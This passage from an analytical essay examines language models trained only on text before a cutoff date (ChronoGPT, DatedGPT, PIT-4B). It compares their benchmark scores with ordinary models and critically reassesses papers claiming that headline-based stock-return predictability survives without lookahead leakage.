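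He and colleagues attribute this mainly to the amount of training text, since Qwen trained on 2.2 trillion tokens, about 31 times as many as ChronoGPT. That ratio is right for the 1999 model. By 2024 the models had trained on about 136 billion tokens, if each new text was used once, so the ratio had fallen to about 16, but the win rate had risen by only four points.

The automatic judge may exaggerate the gap. Kelly and colleagues instead used IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer obeys rules such as a length limit. ChronoGPT-Instruct averaged 25.0% and Qwen1.5-1.8B averaged 23.5%. They don't label this Qwen model as the chat version, so it may be untuned. IFEval also doesn't measure whether an answer is helpful or correct.

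Kelly and colleagues' results are less encouraging than their argument that researchers have to sacrifice "very little" performance to eliminate lookahead bias if the dated model is large enough. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. All figures are percentages, and the dated models are the 2024 versions.

| Model | Dated | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | Average of seven benchmarks |
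|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | Yes | 43.9 | 52.5 | 48.9 |
| PIT-4B | Yes | 72.2 | 54.4 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | No | 62.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 76.0 | 81.8 | 69.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | No | 76.0 | 72.1 | 66.1 |

PIT-4B comes close to the ordinary models on HellaSwag, but on average it only matches a Gemma model a quarter of its size. All three ordinary models are from 2025 or earlier, so the gap to current models is larger.

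How much the cutoff itself lowers a model's performance depends on the period. For recent years, the effect seems small. The tuned DatedGPT models for 2013 and 2024 trained on the same amount of text and averaged 39.4% and 41.8% in tests by Yan and colleagues. A university group could narrow the remaining gap with more computing power. For 1999, the problem is a shortage of text. The first ChronoGPT model reached 37% on HellaSwag after 40 billion tokens, well below the 48% of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model of about the same size. He and colleagues found that further passes through the same corpus didn't help.

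### Whether 54% is a lower bound

A weak dated model can still be useful if it shows how much of another model's success would remain without leakage. He and colleagues try to show this for share prices. They asked models whether each company's headlines from January 2007 to July 2023 were favourable or unfavourable for its stock. They then simulated buying the stocks with favourable news and selling short those with unfavourable news, which earns money if the first group outperforms the second. For each year, they used the ChronoGPT-Instruct model with a cutoff in the previous year.

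They report the Sharpe ratio, which for a portfolio of this kind is the average annual return divided by its standard deviation. ChronoGPT-Instruct earned 8.17% a year with a standard deviation of 8.63%, for a ratio of 0.95. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary model from Meta with twice as many parameters, reached 1.76, and Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat reached 1.53. Dividing 0.95 by these figures gives 54% and 62%, and He and colleagues conclude that at least this share of the predictability persists without leakage.

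The share of Llama's Sharpe ratio that does not depend on leakage is S₀/S, where S is Llama's Sharpe ratio and S₀ is the ratio it would have without leakage. Nobody has observed S₀, so the estimate uses ChronoGPT's Sharpe ratio of 0.95 instead. The estimate is a lower bound only if S₀ is at least 0.95. If S₀ is 0.70, for example, the true share is 40%.

He and colleagues assume that a leak-free Llama would do at least as well as ChronoGPT because it is larger and trained on far more text. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since a third ordinary model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.38 despite being trained on text from after most of the headlines. The same calculation would imply that 250% of that model's predictability survives. He and colleagues also suggest that a dated model may interpret headlines better because it was trained on the market language of their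 time. If so, ChronoGPT has an advantage that a leak-free Llama might lack, which could also make the bound fail.

"At least" is also too strong because the estimate is subject to chance. Over 16.6 years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√16.6, or 0.25, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.95 runs from about 0.5 to 1.4.

If the Sharpe ratio of 0.95 is not due to chance or undetected leaks, it shows that a model could trade on the headlines at least this well without knowing the future. This claim is more modest but holds up better, and it requires no assumption about Llama.

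Yan and colleagues ran a similar test on 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024, and their results show how unstable the 54% figure is.

| Model | Sharpe ratio, He and colleagues | Sharpe ratio, Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct, previous year's cutoff | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| DatedGPT-Instruct, previous year's cutoff | – | 3.20 |
| DatedGPT-Instruct, 2024 cutoff for all years | – | 3.65 |
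| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.38 | 3.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.76 | 3.75 |

With different headlines, years and wording, the smaller Llama's result rose from 0.38 to 3.60. In the newer test, the supposed lower bound for the larger Llama is 16% with ChronoGPT as the clean model and 85% with DatedGPT. Llama's leakage is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the quality of the clean model.

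Comparing two models from the same family, such as those in the two DatedGPT rows, is better. These models have the same size, design and amount of training text, and differ mainly in the dates of that text. The clean versions' Sharpe ratio is 88% of the 2024 version's. This suggests a moderate benefit from leakage, although the 2024 model is also slightly better at general language tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The same comparison gives 96% for the untuned PIT-4B and 59% for the tuned one, so the percentage depends on tuning even within a family.

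Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, or 0.264 percentage points, in the next day's return for each standard deviation of the extra signal. They label each headline +1, 0 or −1, with s_f for the clean model's label and s_b for that of the 2024 model, and fit the next day's return to

β₁ · s_f + β₂ · (s_b − s_f)

Yan and colleagues interpret a positive β₂ as lookahead bias. But the expression can be rearranged as (β₁ − β₂) · s_f + β₂ · s_b, so β₂ is the weight on s_b, the 2024 model's label, when both labels are available. Two clean models that each misread some headlines would normally both get positive weights, because combining two imperfect readings is more accurate than using one. To find out how much of the premium comes from leakage, they could repeat the test with two clean models, for example with cutoffs one and two years before the headline.

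In a different kind of test, Kelly and colleagues found that clean models did better. They turned news from 2014 to May 2020 into embeddings and used past returns to find which features predicted share prices. The portfolio from the tuned clean models earned 11.3% a year beyond what the returns of the 2024 version's portfolio could explain, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Kelly and colleagues suggest that later text changes the embeddings without making them more useful for predicting returns. The method also never asks the model for an opinion on the news, so a remembered outcome may be less able to affect the result.
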